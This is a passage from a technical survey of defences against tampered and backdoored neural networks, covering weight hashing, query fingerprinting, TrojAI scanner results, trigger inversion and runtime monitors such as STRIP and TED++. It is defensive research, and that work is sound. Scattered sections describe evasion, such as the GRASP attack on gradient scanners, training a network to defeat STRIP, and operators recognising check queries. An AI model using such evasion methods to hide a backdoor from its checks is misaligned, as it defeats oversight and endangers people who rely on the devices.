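Here $x_i$ is the next byte, $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", and $T$ is a table that holds the numbers 0 to 255 in shuffled order. Each number appears exactly once, so two different inputs to the table never give the same output. If one byte changes, the running value changes at that point and stays different to the end, so the method always detects a single altered weight in a layer it checks. If several weights in the layer change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of 1 in 256.

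To choose the layers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar estimated how much the network's error $\mathcal{L}$ would grow if a given weight $p$ changed sign. The score is $(p \, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p)^2$, and computing it requires a backward pass before deployment but none on the device. Checking one to five layers detected all 50 attacks on each of six networks, with no false alarms. On a Jetson TX2 board, the check took 0.1 to 1.8 ms, while the networks took 59 to 241 ms to run on the board's GPU.

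Both methods were tested against attacks that ruin a network's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs accuracy to remain normal and may flip a single bit, as in the Rowhammer attacks on full-precision weights. HASHTAG would detect that flip with certainty in a layer it checks but miss it in any other, and on ResNet-18 it checked 2 of 21 layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers are checked, but the attack they tested was not designed to avoid them. A camera's owner should therefore check every layer, perhaps spreading the work over several frames.

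Newer designs build the check into the chip. *SANAI* (November 2026) treats 16 weights as one block, calculates 14 check bits from their upper seven bits, and stores the check bits in the lowest bit of 14 of the weights. A secret key protects the pattern, and flipping any single bit in the block breaks it. The circuit adds 0.4 to 0.5% to the accelerator's area. The check bits replace part of the original weights, so a manufacturer would have to confirm that the model still works as well. *BARE-AI* (October 2026) uses monitors built into the chip and compares a small signature for each layer while the network runs. Neither design helps the owner of an existing camera, who can't add circuits to it.

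Language models are too large to check in full very often. *AttestLLM* instead copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory at regular intervals. If an attacker has altered one layer of 32 and each round examines 4, the chance that $t$ rounds all miss it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{4}{32}\right)^t$$

or 26% after 10 rounds and just under 1% after 35. This assumes that examining the altered layer is sure to reveal the change. AttestLLM looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, and a small enough change might leave the watermark intact.

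### Checking by query

Owners who can't read the weights and have no trusted hardware to report on them can still send the device a few inputs and compare its answers with those of the original model. Ordinary images work badly for this because a tampered model is designed to answer them correctly.

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, searched for images whose answers depend as strongly as possible on the weights:

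$$v = \arg\max_x \left\| \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $W$ is the set of weights, and the double bars denote the sum of the squares of all the derivatives. The derivatives are like those in a gradient map, but taken with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. The search starts from an ordinary image and stays close to it.

One query can't detect changes to every weight. If a network's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $x_1$, so when $x_1 = 0$, changing $w_1$ doesn't affect the output. He and colleagues therefore picked sets of images that together activate as many units as possible. In one example, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 units they wanted to cover.

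The table shows how often at least one answer changed when the device returned only its top label.

| Change to the model | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs labelled "speed limit 100 km/h" | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Stop signs given any wrong label | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Weights converted from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% |

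The face network is the most useful case for understanding backdoors, because the two attacks on stop signs involved no trigger. Those attacks changed the model's answer for most stop signs, so an owner could have found them by testing the model on a few ordinary ones.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They tested five such methods, including a later version of the one by He and colleagues, on 270 modified models. Some of the models recognised traffic signs, and the changes included backdoors, flipped bits and quantisation. The middle column below gives the share of answers that changed, and the last column gives the number of queries needed for a 99% chance of at least one changed answer, if each query is independent.

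| Queries | Answers that changed | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 7 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 8 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 14 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 20 |
| SSF (later version of VerIDeep) | 13.0% | 34 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 63 |

At 20 ms each, 34 queries would take the roadside camera 0.68 seconds. But the percentages are averages over many kinds of change, from crude ones that might alter most answers to careful backdoors that might alter hardly any, so detecting a backdoor could take far more queries. Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest operator can often recognise check queries, so a passed check is weak evidence that the model is intact when the owner distrusts whoever runs the device.

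The black-box theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues sets a firmer limit, because no feasible set of queries would expose their backdoor. Comparing hashes would expose it immediately if the owner has a hash from before the tampering and a trustworthy way to read the device's memory.

Query checks can also raise false alarms, even though an unchanged model on the same hardware should always give the same answers. In He and colleagues' results, the check detects a harmless conversion to 8 bits, and they acknowledge that it can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update. Differences between chips may also cause false alarms. The devices in Shin's tests sometimes gave different answers even on ordinary inputs, and inputs chosen for their sensitivity would probably produce more differences. The manufacturer should therefore record the reference answers on a trusted device of the same type,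 using the converted model.

### Backdoors from before signing

All these checks compare a model with a reference, so they can't detect a fault in the reference. If the supplier of the roadside camera trained its network on poisoned images, the manufacturer would hash and sign a model with a backdoor. The camera would then start and attest correctly, and its answers to every check query would match the reference, but it would still classify the stop sign with the yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

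Kiri and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model's supplier is trustworthy. Provenance records help a little. Microsoft recommends that each model carry evidence of its origin, the system that built it and the integrity of the inputs to that system. Such records could expose a swapped dataset or an unapproved training server, and would help investigators after an attack. But a record showing that the training images came from a certain supplier doesn't show that those images were clean. Someone still has to look for backdoors before signing the model.

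Signing is still worth doing because it limits when an attacker can act. With a signed model and a reliable boot process, an attacker has to break the cryptography or steal a key to tamper with the file during delivery or on the device's storage. The manufacturer can then run its slower tests on one file before release instead of repeating them on thousands of cameras.

### Models that keep learning

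A model that learns on the device has no fixed digest. On a drone like those in the FIRA simulations, the digest could change every few seconds. The owner would see a mismatch after every update, whether or not anyone had attacked the drone.

Attesting the training program instead of the weights doesn't solve this. The owner could confirm that the drone began with the approved model and ran only approved code. But if an attacker poisons the drone's training data by placing marks in front of its camera, the approved code will learn from those marks as designed, and the attestation reports will still be genuine.

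Hashing can still protect part of such a model. If only the last layer learns, the owner can check all the other layers against a fixed digest and keep a signed copy of the last layer after each update. For a ResNet-18 that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign, the last layer has about 22,000 weights, so each copy would take only about 22 KB at 8 bits per weight. The owner could use the copies to restore a safe version, and investigators could use them to find out when the model changed, but they wouldn't prevent the poisoning.

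### The converted model

A laboratory usually inspects a model in its original format, with 32-bit weights. Converting the model for a particular chip produces a new file with an unrelated digest. If the manufacturer signs only the original, the signature can't be used to verify the file on the camera. If it signs only the converted file, the signature is valid, but the laboratory may never have tested that version of the model.

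Two independent teams could each convert the approved original and compare the digests of the results. A malicious quantisation tool on one team's computer, like the one in the rounding attack by Chen and colleagues, would produce a different file. The comparison works only if the tool gives identical output each time, and it fails if both teams download the same compromised version. If the digests match, the manufacturer can sign the converted file along with the digest of the original, so that an auditor can trace the converted file to the original.

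That still leaves open how the converted model behaves. Backdoors have survived conversion between formats, so conversion can't be relied on to remove them. Matching hashes don't guarantee identical behaviour either, because behaviour depends on the arithmetic of the chip and software that run the model as well as on its weights. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) showed that a language model could behave differently on two kinds of hardware even though the weight files had the same SHA-256 digests.

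Manufacturers should therefore test a model in its final format on the device that will run it. For the roadside camera, the laboratory should load the signed file onto a production unit and run the accuracy tests, backdoor scans and any explanation methods there. If the unit has too little memory for a scan, the laboratory can at least run a large set of images through the unit and compare its labels with the original model's. A driver or compiler update can alter the arithmetic without changing the weights, so the manufacturer should record the driver and compiler versions next to the digest and repeat the tests when any of the three changes.

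## Scanners that look for backdoors without explanations

A manufacturer checking a model before signing it usually has no clean version to compare it with, so it needs a scanner that works without one. The best evidence on such scanners comes from the TrojAI programme, because it scored them on models their developers had never seen.

### How TrojAI tested scanners

Reese and colleagues describe a collection of 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. It included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, the organisers divided the models into three sets and released one for the teams to develop their scanners on. Each team then submitted its scanner as a software package, and NIST ran it without a network connection on a second, hidden set. A third set, also hidden, showed whether a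 team had tuned its scanner to the second through repeated submissions. In later rounds, the organisers released fewer models for development, sometimes only one clean and one tampered.

The programme first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for a scanner that gives probability $p$ to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering "50%" for every model scores 0.69. A scanner that is 90% sure a clean model is tampered scores 2.30 on that model, and one that is 100% sure scores infinity. Teams spent so much time adjusting their scanners' confidence that the programme switched to AUC, which depends only on how the scanner ranks the models. But AUC doesn't include a threshold for raising an alarm, so a manufacturer can't read a false-alarm rate from it.

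The two main approaches were weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that forces a particular label. The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | not listed | 0.91 |
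| Image classification, December 2020 | not listed | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | not listed |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | not listed |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

In the first three image rounds, trigger inversion scored 0.91 or 0.92, while the attribution method of Sikka and colleagues scored 0.72 to 0.89 on other models from the same rounds. The perfect score for language models came from a hidden set of only 12 models, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

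Weight analysis did much worse in the second object-detection round, which used more varied datasets and network designs than the first. Scanners often performed poorly on unfamiliar models. When the organisers ran scanners from three of the image rounds on each other's models, a scanner that did well on the December 2020 models did poorly on models from the rounds before and after. One team's scanners became more general with each round, but a manufacturer should still expect to recalibrate a scanner for its own models.

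### Statistical oddities in the weights

A typical weight scanner calculates at least a few dozen numbers for each layer, such as the mean, spread and largest value of its weights. It may also calculate singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. A classifier trained on known clean and tampered models then learns which combinations suggest tampering. The scanner needs no images and doesn't have to run the model.

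One scanner processed all the models in the PDF malware round in 613 seconds, or about 5 seconds each if that covers the 120 models in the hidden set. The same team's scanner took 34 hours in the second object-detection round because it extracted many more features and calculated singular values for many layers.

Comparing weights between models is difficult because two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their hidden units in a different order, so weights at the same position may not correspond. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem but discards their positions. For traffic-sign transformers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For ResNets fine-tuned from a public model, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because the ResNets' units were already in the same order.

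Some backdoors leave a simpler trace in the last layer. If a trigger works on images from every class, the network has to map a much wider range of features to the target label than to the others. When the values entering the last layer can't be negative, this tends to increase the target label's weights. A scanner can add up the weights for each label and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the highest sum and the next by the full range. For sums of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the result is 5/7, or 0.71. If the highest sum were 5, it would be 0.33.

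Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. This is probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes to its weights, but they caution that other differences between the networks may have contributed.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion starts with some clean images and a label $t$ that the attacker might have chosen. It pastes a pattern $p$ onto each image $x$, with a mask $m$ that controls where the pattern appears and how strongly:

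$$\hat{x} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The scanner then looks for the smallest patch that makes the network $f$ give label $t$ to all the images:

$$\min_{m,p} \sum_x \mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}), t) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the network gives another label, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. Almost any label can be forced by covering enough of the image with a picture of that class. With a backdoor, a patch the size of a sticker may be enough, so an unusually small mask for one label is a warning sign.

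The search is slow because every step needs a forward and a backward pass for each image, and the scanner has to repeat the search for every label. On the roadside camera, one step with 32 images would take 1.28 seconds. With 1,000 steps for each of 43 labels, the scan would take about 15 hours. Finding a trigger that works only on stop signs requires a search over pairs of labels, and searching all 1,806 pairs would take 27 days.

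Some TrojAI teams avoided most of this work by abandoning unpromising searches early. K-Arm, which repeatedly chooses the label whose trigger is shrinking fastest or is already small, reduced scanning time by 62 to 99%. The first object-detection round allowed 10 minutes per model, but older scanners needed an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN met the limit by concentrating on the most likely pairs of labels and the most responsive parts of the image.

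Text needs a different search because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually. PICCOLO replaces an unknown word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. For large language models, BAIT looks for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. It adds a possible first word of that response after ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models, most of which its developers had fine-tuned. It may be less useful against a backdoor with no fixed response, such as one that inserts different security flaws into different programs.

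An attacker can also make inversion harder. The GRASP attack changes how a model responds to inputs near the trigger, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. In its developers' tests, GRASP evaded gradient-based scanners without weakening the backdoor.

### Small models in many copies

Both approaches suit edge devices. One scan covers every camera that runs the same file, and a scan that would take 15 hours on a camera might take minutes on a large computer. Small networks also have less spare capacity for hiding a backdoor, especially when the task already uses most of it.

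Weight analysis needs reference models, but perhaps not many. In an experiment on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, a detector using sorted weights achieved an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models. The AUC reached 0.99 even when the training and test triggers differed. A manufacturer could train 20 small sign classifiers, although it would have to guess what kinds of backdoor to plant in them. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the scanner could subtract the original weights and examine only the changes.

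Quantisation complicates both methods. Reese and colleagues warn that it can alter the weights in ways that look like a backdoor or hide one, so the reference models would need the same conversion. Trigger inversion needs gradients, which a compiled model normally doesn't provide. Scanning the original file avoids these problems but would miss a backdoor planted during conversion, as in the rounding attack by Chen and colleagues.

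### Scanners that take milliseconds

Two scanners published in May 2026 need neither images nor gradients because they examine only the end of the network. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, start from what a trigger has to achieve there. Suppose it changes the values entering the last layer from $h$ to $h + \delta$. To make the network choose the target label $t$ over another label $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, it must satisfy

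$$(w_t - w_j)^\top h + (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j) > \Delta$$

where $w_i$ are the weights for label $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant added to its score. For a stop sign, the first term favours "stop", so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this with larger weights for the target label, with weights that respond more to $\delta$, or with a larger $b_t$. In one tampered ResNet-18, the target label's weights were not noticeably larger, but its constant was the largest of all the labels. Adding up the weights alone could miss that backdoor.

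DFBScanner calculates several measures of the weights and constants for each label. It combines them into anomaly scores and compares these with a profile of clean models. If the match is poor, it flags the model and identifies the label with the highest score as the likely target.

HTell, from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feeds random numbers into the network's head, the final block that turns features into class scores. It works in four steps:

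1. It runs a few images of random noise through the network to find the range of values that normally reaches the head.
2. It chooses a distribution to match. If the values are never negative, it draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it usually uses a normal distribution centred on zero.
3. It feeds many sets of these numbers directly into the head and records the scores.
4. It flags the model if the responses concentrate unusually strongly on one label.

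For a head with a single layer and numbers between 0 and 1, the average score for label $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_{ik} + b_i$$

so the probes respond to both the weights and the constant. If the layer has 512 inputs, adding just 0.01 to each of the target label's weights raises its average score by 2.56.

| | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered models in the tests | over 5,000 | over 6,000 |
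| Caught | 97.17% | 99.03% |
| False alarms | 0.95% | 2.11% |
| Average time per model | about 1 ms on a CPU | 12.69 ms |
| Access needed | weights of the last layer | ability to run the head separately |

For comparison, Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse takes more than 8 days to scan a model with 250 classes.

We found no timings of either scanner on an edge device, but both need little arithmetic. In a ResNet-18 that recognises 43 signs, the last layer has 22,016 weights. Running 1,000 HTell probes through it would take about 22 million multiplications, roughly 1% of a normal forward pass on a 224 by 224 image. A drone that learns in flight could therefore run the check after every update, when comparing hashes would not help, though a backdoor that was still forming might be too weak to detect.

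The error rates come from test collections that the developers built, and models hidden from the developers, like TrojAI's, would be a stricter test. The developers describe their collections mainly in terms of triggers that work on every class. A trigger that affects only one class, such as a yellow sticker that works only on stop signs, might leave a weaker trace. An attacker who controls training could also try to keep the last layer looking normal, and Reese and colleagues see this weakness in weight-based scanners generally.

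The false-alarm rates matter most to someone who scans many models. If 100 of 100,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors, DFBScanner would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 950 clean models. HTell would catch 99 and wrongly flag about 2,100. A manufacturer that checks a few models a year could investigate every alarm.

### Scanning with queries alone

An owner who can't open the model file can still query the device, and *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs only the top label for each query. It treats three clean images as points in space, which together define a plane. Every other point on the plane is a mixture of the three images, often an exaggerated one. The scanner queries the model at a grid of these points and colours each by its label.

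In a clean model, the three original classes cover much of the map. In a tampered model, their regions tend to shrink and the target label surrounds them. To measure this, Su and colleagues use the share $p_m$ of the map that each label covers:

$$H = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_m p_m^\alpha, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

A low $H$ means that one label dominates. $H$ is 1.26 if four labels cover 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the map, and 0.25 if they cover 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. A second measure is the share of the map that the three original classes cover.

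A grid of 100 by 100 points needs 10,000 forward passes, or 200 seconds on the roadside camera. Because the method uses only labels, it can test the compiled model on the NPU. The map extends far beyond the three images, where many pixel values would be outside the range of an ordinary picture. A camera that accepts only 8-bit images would clip these values, which could change the map.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the trigger itself without using gradients. The owner chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter. For a patch, the search starts with a random one and repeatedly changes a pixel, its shape or its position. It keeps changes that make the patch more effective, and early on it also keeps some that make it less effective, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre patch. This method is called simulated annealing.

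The attack success rate is a poor guide when searching for a trigger because most small improvements to the trigger don't change any labels. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version of the rate that reflects partial progress, so it probably needs class scores as well as labels. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across the attacks they tested, including triggers that work on only one class.

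The search could still be slow on a small device: with 5,000 steps and 20 images per step, the camera would take about 24 hours to test all 43 labels. An owner who cares most about stop signs being misclassified as speed limit signs could test that one pair in 33 minutes. Neither black-box scanner could find the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Clean models with accidental triggers

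A scanner can find a small, effective trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with, and wrongly report a backdoor. Such accidental triggers are called natural Trojans. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean image classifier in which a patch of 25 by 25 pixels caused 78% of hummingbirds to be labelled as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak.

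Traffic signs are especially prone to this problem because many differ only in a small symbol. A patch showing an "8" could turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign, and a scanner might report a backdoor. In the second TrojAI round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The planted patches covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let the scanner ABS search for patches up to the maximum size, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models. A lower limit would reduce false alarms but miss some larger planted patches.

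EX-RAY checks whether a reconstructed trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. For a trigger that turns stop signs into speed limits, it works as follows:

1. It finds the smallest set of internal units whose values, when swapped between clean images of the two classes, also swap the labels.
2. It finds the corresponding set for clean stop signs and stop signs with the trigger.
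3. If the two sets overlap substantially, it treats the trigger as natural.

This test should identify the yellow sticker as a planted trigger, since yellow squares don't normally distinguish the two signs. Adding EX-RAY to ABS removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms and improved overall accuracy by 17 to 41%, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could evade the test by choosing a trigger that looks like part of the target sign.

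Liu and colleagues also tried an attribution method, DeepLIFT, for the same purpose. They compared the units it rated most important in images of the target class with those it rated most important in images with the trigger. The distance between the two should have been smaller for the clean model, where the trigger is natural, but in their example it was 0.21 for the clean model and 0.22 for the tampered one. The units that matter for each image were less useful for this purpose than the units that separate the two classes.

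A trigger's success rate can also help identify a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe tests that searched for patches in traffic-sign models. Apart from patches that matched a planted trigger, the testers found no small patch on a sign that worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked. But the programme had selected models with reliable backdoors. A real attacker may accept a weaker one, since a sticker that works a third of the time could still be useful on a road where thousands of cars pass it.

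The programme also tested its scanners on backdoors too weak for the official rounds. For question-answering models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For large language models, four scanners that had scored a perfect 1.0 varied widely on a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing.

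## Runtime monitors of inputs and activations

A backdoor that gets past the scanners does nothing until the device receives an input containing the trigger. A runtime monitor looks for such inputs while the device is working. It tests each input, or the values that the input produces inside the network, and raises an alarm if they look abnormal, but it doesn't explain the model's decision.

### Blending the input with clean images

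A sticker that controls the network's label for an image usually still controls it when the rest of the image is hard to recognise. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) bases a test on this. The monitor makes $N$ copies of the input image, blends each with a different clean image, and runs the network on all of them. In one example, the network's answers for a handwritten 8 varied when the monitor blended in other digits. When the 8 had a small square in the corner, the answer was always 7, the attacker's target.

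The monitor scores the image by the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to label $i$ for copy $n$, and $M$ is the number of labels. A low $H$ is suspicious. Here is an invented example with two copies of each stop sign:

| Image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
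| Clean | 50% stop, 50% yield (1.00) | 50% stop, 25% yield, 25% no entry (1.50) | 1.25 |
| With sticker | 99.9% speed limit, 0.1% stop (0.01) | 99.5% speed limit, 0.5% stop (0.05) | 0.03 |

The formula measures how evenly the network spreads probability across labels for each copy, not whether the copies get different labels. If the network gave one copy the label "yield" and the next "no entry", each with probability near 1, $H$ would be close to zero. The test works because blending a clean image with others usually spreads the probability over several labels. Computing $H$ requires the device to return probabilities, not just its top label.

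To choose a threshold, the owner measures $H$ on clean images and picks the value below which, say, 1% of them should fall. For a network that recognises 43 traffic signs, the average $H$ on clean images was 0.53 and the 1% threshold was 0.081. All 2,000 images with a trigger scored lower than all 2,000 clean ones. However, a test on 2,000 clean images can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, which would mean about 1,300 false alarms a day on the roadside camera. On handwritten digits, the test missed 1.85% of the square triggers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

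STRIP also detected a faint cartoon cat spread over the whole image, a kind of trigger that SentiNet detects poorly. The margin was tiny, with a lowest score of 0.0035 for clean images and a highest score of 0.0024 for triggered ones.

Most tests used 100 copies, but ten were enough for the traffic signs. On a server GPU, which can process ten copies together, the check took 6.1 ms, compared with 4.6 ms for an ordinary prediction. The roadside camera runs one pass at a time, so ten copies would take 200 ms and it could check two of every five frames. With 100 copies it could check one in 25. STRIP needs no backward pass, so an NPU that runs a pass in 2 ms could check every frame with ten copies. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes a black-box monitor for object detectors that also uses many altered copies, and lists the extra time as a limitation.

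Gaps between checks matter most for machines that act on camera input. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that moved in the attacker's chosen direction while a trigger was in view and resumed its task when the trigger disappeared. A monitor that checked only one frame in 25 could miss the attack entirely.

### Triggers that blending misses

If a sticker works only on stop signs, blending in another sign can hide the stop sign and disable the sticker, so the scores look normal. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that worked on seven of ten classes and found that scores still differed between triggered and clean images. They count this as a failure because an owner would need triggered examples to know what difference to look for.

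They also trained a network to evade the test, using randomly labelled blends of triggered images. The attack still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images had similar scores. However, clean images now scored above 3.0, out of a maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. This means the network's predictions for every blend were spread almost evenly across the classes, which an owner could notice before installing the network.

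STRIP transfers unevenly to other kinds of model. In *IDEA* (2026), which tests agents that operate apps by looking at the screen, it caught 93.7% of patch triggers with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of any other trigger type. *STEP* (2026) reports almost perfect detection in a speaker-recognition model when the trigger was a sound added to the recording. SCALE-UP, a related monitor that amplifies the input instead of blending it, did no better than chance there. Audio models usually normalize the volume of every recording first, which cancels the amplification.

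### Comparing internal values with a clean profile

Other monitors read values that the network has already computed and compare them with values from clean images. Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020), in *CLEANN*, designed an early one for embedded hardware. It has two stages:

1. It cuts the image into small squares, converts each into a set of frequencies, and tries to rebuild it from five entries in a dictionary of 1,000 typical clean squares. It blanks out regions that it can't rebuild well.
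2. It does much the same with the values in the network's second-to-last layer. It then passes the rebuilt values to the rest of the network, which often restores the correct label.

On a traffic-sign network with a white square as the trigger, CLEANN reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to zero without lowering clean accuracy, and restored the correct label for 94.7% of triggered images. With a Firefox logo as the trigger, 1.7% of attacks still succeeded. CLEANN stopped every attack that used a watermark over a face, but it recovered the right name only 41% of the time because the watermark hid so much of the face. All of these triggers were meant to work on any image, so the tests don't cover triggers that work only on some images, which defeat STRIP.

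Javaheripi and colleagues derive a limit on false alarms. If an image has $K^2$ squares, each described by $d$ numbers, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the distance at which a square counts as abnormal, then with enough clean samples

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{K^2}$$

A 32 by 32 image has 64 squares of 4 by 4 pixels, so keeping the false-alarm rate per image below 1% means keeping $d/\varepsilon^2$, the limit for each square, below about 0.016%. The paper lists $\varepsilon^2$ as 0.0005 for this stage, which would put the limit far above 100% and make it meaningless. If 0.0005 is instead the permitted rate for each square, the monitor could flag up to about 3% of clean images, which is too many for a camera that checks every frame.

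Setting up the traffic-sign monitor required 430 unlabelled clean images and took about 11 seconds on a desktop GPU. In use, the software version handled 11 frames a second on the processor of a Jetson TX2 board and 28 on the GPU. At 11 frames a second, each frame takes 91 ms, slightly longer than the 80 ms between the roadside camera's frames. The software spends most of its time choosing dictionary entries one after another, which GPUs do badly. A custom FPGA circuit did this step up to 10 times faster than a CPU and 18 times faster than a GPU.

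Javaheripi and colleagues reject STRIP as too demanding for embedded devices because it makes repeated passes, but a monitor with no extra passes isn't necessarily fast. STRIP took 6.1 ms on an older GPU, while CLEANN, which makes no extra passes, took about 36 ms for images of the same size. The comparison is rough because the networks were different.

### Following an image through the layers

Newer monitors look at many layers. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, improved on an earlier method called TED, which stores the internal values of a few clean images from each class. Suppose the camera labels an image "speed limit". At each layer, TED sorts the stored images by how close their values are to those of the new image, and records the position of the first real speed limit sign:

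$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : \text{the } k\text{th closest clean image has the predicted label}\}$$

For a real speed limit sign, this rank should be low at most layers. A stop sign with a sticker starts out near other stop signs, so its rank might be 60 in an early layer and 1 in the last.

TED can fail when a triggered image is far from all the stored ones, because a speed limit sign may still be the closest. TED++ therefore assigns the worst rank if even the nearest speed limit sign is further away than normal for that class. It flags an image whose ranks across all the layers don't fit the pattern of clean images.

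Le and colleagues compared five monitors on traffic signs. TED and TED++ had access to five clean images per class. IBD-PSC, another method related to SCALE-UP, amplifies values inside the network. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing triggered images from clean ones.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
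| Blended over the image | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Works only on certain classes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Average of nine attacks | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The fourth row matters most for the attack on stop signs. In it, STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC did no better than guessing, while TED++ did well. STRIP's results also depended on the network. Its AUC was only 0.64 for a patch on small everyday photographs, although Gao and colleagues had used it to separate clean and triggered photographs perfectly with other patches and a smaller network.

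An AUC of 0.92 means that in 8% of pairs of one clean and one triggered image, the clean image looks more suspicious, so TED++ would raise far more than one false alarm a day. It also needs examples of rare signs. Its average AUC fell to 0.88 with only two images per class, and to 0.87 with no images for 40% of the classes.

A common version of ResNet-18 for 32 by 32 images has four stages, whose outputs contain 122,880 numbers in total. Comparing these with the outputs for 215 stored images takes about 26 million multiplications, only roughly 5% of a forward pass. Storing the outputs for all 215 images in full would take about 26 MB at one byte per number, which is too much for a microcontroller but not for a Jetson or a phone. An NPU would also have to send all 122,880 numbers to the main processor for every new image.

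Companies are developing similar monitors. In March 2026, ObjectSecurity presented one that checks a model layer by layer and is intended for naval and defence systems with limited computing power. The company claims minimal overhead, but its announcement includes no measurements.

### Repairing a flagged prediction

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore the correct label, as Februus does, but changes the network's internal values instead of the image. A separate monitor has to flag suspicious images, and FIRE treats every flagged image as triggered.

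The idea is that a trigger shifts the network's internal values in roughly the same direction each time, so subtracting that shift should restore the original label. FIRE estimates it at five points in the network:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{altered}})$$

The three averages come from the images flagged so far, 100 clean images, and blurred and recoloured copies of the flagged images. The copies help because blurring and recolouring tend to damage a trigger more than real content. FIRE subtracts $b$ at the first point and runs the rest of the network. If the label doesn't change, it tries the next point.

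On a traffic-sign network with a patch trigger, FIRE raised accuracy on triggered images from 3.7% without a repair to 76.5% for the first flagged image and 87.0% for the tenth. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, accuracy after repair was only 20.3% for the first and 42.3% for the tenth. Each repair took 11 to 27 ms on an A100 GPU, after a start-up of just over 200 ms. ZIP, which cleans images with an image-generating model, took at least 1.4 seconds and was less accurate than FIRE by the tenth image in all 21 settings.

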